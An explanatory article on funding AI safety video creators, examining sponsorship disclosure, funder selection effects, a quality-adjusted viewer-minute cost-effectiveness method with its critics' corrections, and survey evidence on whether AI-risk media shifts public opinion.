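Disclosure helps most when viewers wouldn't otherwise know who paid for a message. If the two family influencers had named Build American AI, their followers could have looked it up and judged the posts accordingly. Platforms only partly help with disclosure. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines a sponsorship on YouTube as a video that a company has fully or partly funded. A nonprofit's grant to a whole channel doesn't fit that definition neatly, so FLI's requirement that creators disclose its support may cover cases that a YouTube label misses.

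A notice also has to catch the viewer's attention. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article about grants for journalism on AI, complains that most readers scroll past the line naming the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as a funder and have never heard of the center. The article offers no data, but the problem is plausible. "Supported by the Future of Life Institute" means little to someone who doesn't know what FLI campaigns for.

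A funding disclosure on a video also doesn't cover the experts who appear in it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement who writes for Techdirt, raised this problem about a documentary that presents Tristan Harris as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. Harris's Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from FLI, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The grant doesn't make Harris wrong, and he may have held the same views without it. But an accelerator grantee could interview someone like him, correctly disclose its own grant, and still leave viewers thinking that an independent expert had confirmed the funder's position.

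A funder's influence is hardest to see in its choice of whom to support. Suppose a hundred creators apply, half of them alarmed about AI and half sceptical, and the funder supports ten of the alarmed ones. All ten believe what they say and name the funder. The funder has made one opinion much more prominent without paying anyone to change their mind. Viewers can't correct for this because they see the ten videos and know nothing of the other ninety proposals.

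Huxiu makes a similar point about Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who supports Protect What's Human. Her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with an AI chatbot. The article accepts that her grief is genuine, but argues that a campaign can select and amplify true testimony for political ends. All kinds of campaigns do this, and a bereaved parent has every right to join one. But her testimony, however sincere, doesn't show how common such cases are.

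FLI has been more open than Build American AI about what it wants. Lorenz had to obtain the industry group's instructions to influencers, whereas FLI publishes the accelerator's priority topics, including the "race-to-replace" and loss of control. Viewers can look these up, but few will, and the required notice doesn't have to mention them. Viewers also can't tell from the notice whether a creator changed a proposal to suit the list. Someone planning a series on AI in medicine might propose one on AI accidents instead because it seemed more likely to be funded, and the finished videos would carry the same acknowledgement either way.

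FLI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many applications it rejects and what they were about, though those figures would still leave out people who never apply. FLI's web page for the accelerator describes AI companies as "recklessly racing unchecked" towards systems they cannot control. A science presenter who thinks this is wrong or unproven is unlikely to spend half an hour on the application form.

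## What the money buys

Funders of AI safety videos can easily count views, but most of them want later results, such as a new researcher or a letter to a legislator. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, which Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published in September 2025, compares channels by what they deliver per dollar. They modelled it on the work of GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness. Both authors have ties to Manifund, a funding platform that has backed AI safety videos. Chen works there, and Abramovitch gives away some of its money. In April 2026, Chen wrote in a discussion called *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that Manifund was not preparing any more analyses of this kind.

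### How the estimate works

Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, started with viewer-minutes. One viewer-minute is one person watching for one minute. He used a script to collect the length and view count of each video on a channel, multiplied the two, and assumed, based on conversations with creators, that people watch 33% of a video on average. When a creator sent him actual viewing data, he used that instead.

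The assumption seems about right for long, scripted videos. 80,000 Hours later reported that viewers watched 29% of one of its videos and 35% of another. It may be too high for podcasts. Michael Trazzi said people watch about 12% of his most popular ones. If other podcasts are similar, the assumption nearly triples their estimated viewer-minutes.

Abramovitch counted both the money spent and the makers' time as costs, valuing their time at a market rate even if nobody paid them. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores for a while by not paying themselves. He then subtracted income from advertising and sponsors, which cut The Cognitive Revolution's cost by two-thirds and tripled its score.

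The last step adjusts for quality. The result is a quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

- Audience is 1 for a random member of the world's population and higher for people with more influence, money or relevant talent. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10.
- Fidelity reflects how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1. If an evaluator would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, the video scores 0.25.
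- Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how far the evaluator agrees with the message. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

Suppose a 12-minute video costs $5,000 and draws 100,000 views. If viewers watch a third of it on average, that is 400,000 viewer-minutes, or 80 per dollar. With an audience weight of 4, fidelity of 0.5 and alignment of 1, the video scores 160 QAVM per dollar. With the weights Abramovitch gave Miles (12, 1 and 1), it would score 960. All three weights are judgements, so two people who agree on the views and the cost can still reach scores that differ by a factor of six. Abramovitch expected such disagreements and invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

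### What the channels scored

By this method, good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that paying YouTube to promote a video buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, since a view of about 15 seconds costs around three cents. A Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same number, or 24 if each American viewer counts three times.

The gap is smaller than it looks. The channels' scores include quality weights, while the 8 minutes are unweighted. On the other hand, the advertising figures leave out the cost of making the video, and people who choose to watch something probably pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end.

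Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money, did best relative to cost, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth, with or without the quality weights, because it had spent $4,395,132. According to Abramovitch, that was more than all the other channels had spent combined.

### Robert Miles recalculated

Abramovitch could not reach Miles, so he estimated both the viewer-minutes and the cost. Using the script, he estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He put the cost at $1 million, for ten years of work at $100,000 a year. That makes about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any quality weights.

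Miles replied in the comments on the EA Forum version of the analysis, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*. YouTube had recorded 773,130 hours of viewing on his channel, or 46.4 million minutes, and his grants came to roughly $300,000, which gives about 155 viewer-minutes per dollar. Adding an estimated 97.3 million minutes from his videos for Computerphile brings the total to 143.7 million, or about 479 per dollar, 15 times the original estimate.

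Chen answered that the $1 million included earnings Miles had given up, for instance while he was funding his own work. Counting Computerphile and keeping the cost at $1 million gives about 144. The $300,000 is the better figure for donors judging what past grants achieved, and the $1 million is better for those who want to pay someone else to do the same job, since few people would do it for what Miles received.

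Even for past grants, 479 is probably too high. It includes early Computerphile videos that Miles did not attribute to his funding, and without them the figure falls to about 404. It also counts all the viewing on Computerphile as a result of the grants, although the channel supplied the audience. But some of the grant money went to his other projects, so the videos cost donors less than $300,000.

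### Other corrections, and minutes against views

Trazzi found a similar problem with his own TikTok clips. Abramovitch, who had the clips' view counts but not their watch time, estimated 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi calculated 4.15 million viewer-minutes over 13 weeks, or about 160 per dollar even at Abramovitch's higher estimate of the cost. They also disagreed about quality: Abramovitch gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1, which would turn 160 viewer-minutes into 16 QAVM. Trazzi gave them a weight of about 1, after halving his initial fidelity figure to match Abramovitch's scale.

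FLI's podcast, its only project in the ranking, received far too high a score. Abramovitch credited the podcast with all 17 million views on FLI's YouTube channel, but Trazzi pointed out that about 12 million of those were of three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast had about 1 million. The $500,000 cost estimate probably covered only the podcast, so the true figure would be about 2 views per dollar instead of 34.

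Trazzi also objected to the audience weights of 12 for Miles and 4 for Rational Animations. Abramovitch had based the higher weight on the poll in which everyone named Miles first. He and Chen had considered using income as a rough guide to an audience's value, which would have given the average American a weight of about 7. They thought this might be too controversial, and Abramovitch added that he would rather reach a poor computer science student than a property developer in Miami. His weights suit a funder looking for future researchers, but one that wants voters to understand AI has less reason to count each Miles viewer as equal to three Rational Animations viewers.

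Michael Dickens, another commenter, doubted that minutes were the right unit. He suspected that the first minute someone watches matters far more than the hundredth, in which case the method overrates long videos. He re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, using the original data, which included the errors Trazzi had found. Seven of his ten results appear below.

| Channel | Cost in the original estimate | Views per dollar |
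|---|---|---|
| Michael Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| FLI's podcast | $500,000 | 35 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1,000,000 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4,395,132 | 5 |

Short clips, which Abramovitch had rated among the poorer investments, now ranked first by a wide margin. Abramovitch agreed that later minutes are worth less, but not much less. He was fairly sure he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. He argued that few people have ever acted because of a video of a minute or less.

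Doom Debates came last in Dickens's ranking, with about one view per dollar. Its host replied that a new show spends heavily at first and finds its audience later, so a snapshot favours older channels. Abramovitch had left growth out on purpose because he expected every creator to predict a lot of growth.

### Whether viewers act

Trazzi suggested looking at what viewers do. His example was Siliconversations, which has received money from FLI. One of the channel's videos urged people to email their representatives about AI and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations drew far more views but fewer emails. Trazzi thought Siliconversations got more emails because it had devoted the entire video to the request.

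An email is firmer evidence than a view because someone had to act to send it, but many people send more than one. Andrea Miotti reported in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that about 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. At that rate, 2,000 emails would come from about 375 people, or about one person for every 200 views. The comparison also favours Siliconversations, because the whole purpose of its video was to get viewers to send emails. It leaves out slower effects, such as a student watching Rational Animations and taking a job in AI safety three years later.

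80,000 Hours has published the fullest accounts of any channel. Its first long video for AI in Context, about a scenario called AI 2027, cost about $160,000 including staff time. This is higher than the $126,000 in the table, probably because 80,000 Hours valued staff time differently. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, at a cost of $0.11 per hour. The next video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views, at a cost of $0.39 per hour.

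These are very low prices for attention. In Abramovitch's units, they are about 545 and 154 viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with 8 for paid promotion. The value of an hour of viewing is much less certain. 80,000 Hours estimated that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and may pay less attention. On that estimate, the AI 2027 video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. The charity considered even the high end cheap compared with its other programmes, but it did not have good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behaviour, and it had not decided what it wanted them to do.

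### Whether viewers change their minds

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to human survival, has tried to measure changes in opinion. In a comment on Abramovitch's analysis, its founder said that, on average, 22% of people exposed to its media work come to see AI as an existential risk and keep that view.

The evidence for the word "continue" is weak. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI. The researchers counted a success if AI moved up someone's list or newly appeared on it. The success rate averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. The researchers did not measure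 how long the change lasted, but cited earlier work in which about half of such effects persisted. The 22% probably comes from a similar adjustment.

There was also no control group. People who answer a question about extinction, watch a clip about AI and then see the same question again can guess which answer the researchers expect. The 40% figure leaves out anyone who moved AI down the list, so part of it could be due to chance. The average probability participants gave for AI causing human extinction is a better measure, because rises and falls offset each other. It rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

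A follow-up in April 2023, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans. After a piece in The Economist, 52% of its audience changed their lists, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. More trusted outlets generally had larger effects, which fits FLI's belief that a trusted presenter helps. But the items also differed in content and length, and participants in the earlier surveys trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

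In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reported a larger effect from less material. After about three minutes of it, 79% of 100 participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weaker evidence than asking the same question before and after would give, because it is easy to say yes when asked directly whether a message has made you more concerned.

Newcomers may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand shifted more. That may only be because the better-informed people started with high estimates and had less room to move. The audience was also hardly typical of the public, since its median estimate was 50%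 before the event.

A randomised experiment gives the best evidence that a warning can change opinions at all. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, assigned Americans to read one of five sets of articles and analysed 815 responses. Four sets described AI neutrally, with or without language that made it sound human, and that language made little or no difference. The fifth set, which 97 people read, warned of catastrophic risks and substantially changed their views. However, the researchers paid people to read the articles, tested their comprehension and questioned them straight afterwards. People watching a video on their phones can leave after ten seconds and may forget it within days.

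Public awareness of extinction risk from AI has grown. In December 2022, about 7% of the Observatory's participants mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any of its material. The figure was 12% in April 2023 and 24% in a later survey, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. ChatGPT appeared just before the first of these surveys, and AI has been in the news ever since, so nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to videos.

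Awareness may not lead to action either. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. It argues that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

### What this implies for the accelerator

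Abramovitch and Chen did not evaluate the accelerator, but their method can be used to estimate what a grant would have to achieve. FLI's planned budget implies an average grant of $40,000. To match a good channel at 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, that grant would need to produce 6 to 12 million QAVM. Abramovitch gave every channel an audience weight of at least 2. With a weight of 2, fidelity of 0.5 and full alignment, one viewer-minute is worth one QAVM. If viewers watch a third of each ten-minute video on average, the grant would have to bring in 1.8 to 3.6 million views. A large technology channel might reach that total with a few videos, but a newcomer on TikTok would find it very hard to match the viewing time, because each view of a clip lasts only seconds.

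The method probably undervalues the audiences FLI most wants. A teacher's followers would get a low audience weight because few of them are likely to become AI researchers. Janet Oganah's viewers in East Africa would count for even less if the weight were based on income. Many of these people are new to the subject, but that doesn't raise their weight. One commenter suggested giving more weight to viewers who don't already subscribe to a channel. This would help a channel dedicated to AI safety when it reaches newcomers, but it wouldn't suit a general channel, where even the longest-standing subscribers may never have heard of AI risk.

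FLI's preference for general audiences would look better on a measure that counted people's first encounters with AI safety, and the Harvard survey gives some reason to think those encounters matter. The preference would be harder to justify if the aim were to recruit researchers, because the best evidence on recruitment concerns Miles, whose audience is unusually technical.

FLI also can't assume that its next grant will do as well as the average channel in the ranking. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average returns, whereas a funder needs to know the return on the next dollar. He also looked mostly at channels that people in the field could name. Another commenter noted that judging videos as an investment would require counting projects that collapsed or never found an audience. Even a proven team can't reliably repeat a hit. The MechaHitler video cost slightly more than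 the AI 2027 video but drew less than a third of the views, although Hank Green urged his followers to watch it twice.

With results this uneven, one or two of FLI's first 30 projects could account for most of the views. FLI would need figures from all 30, including the failures, to know what a typical grant achieved. For established creators, it could also compare each AI video with the channel's usual numbers to see whether regular viewers stayed for the new subject or skipped it.
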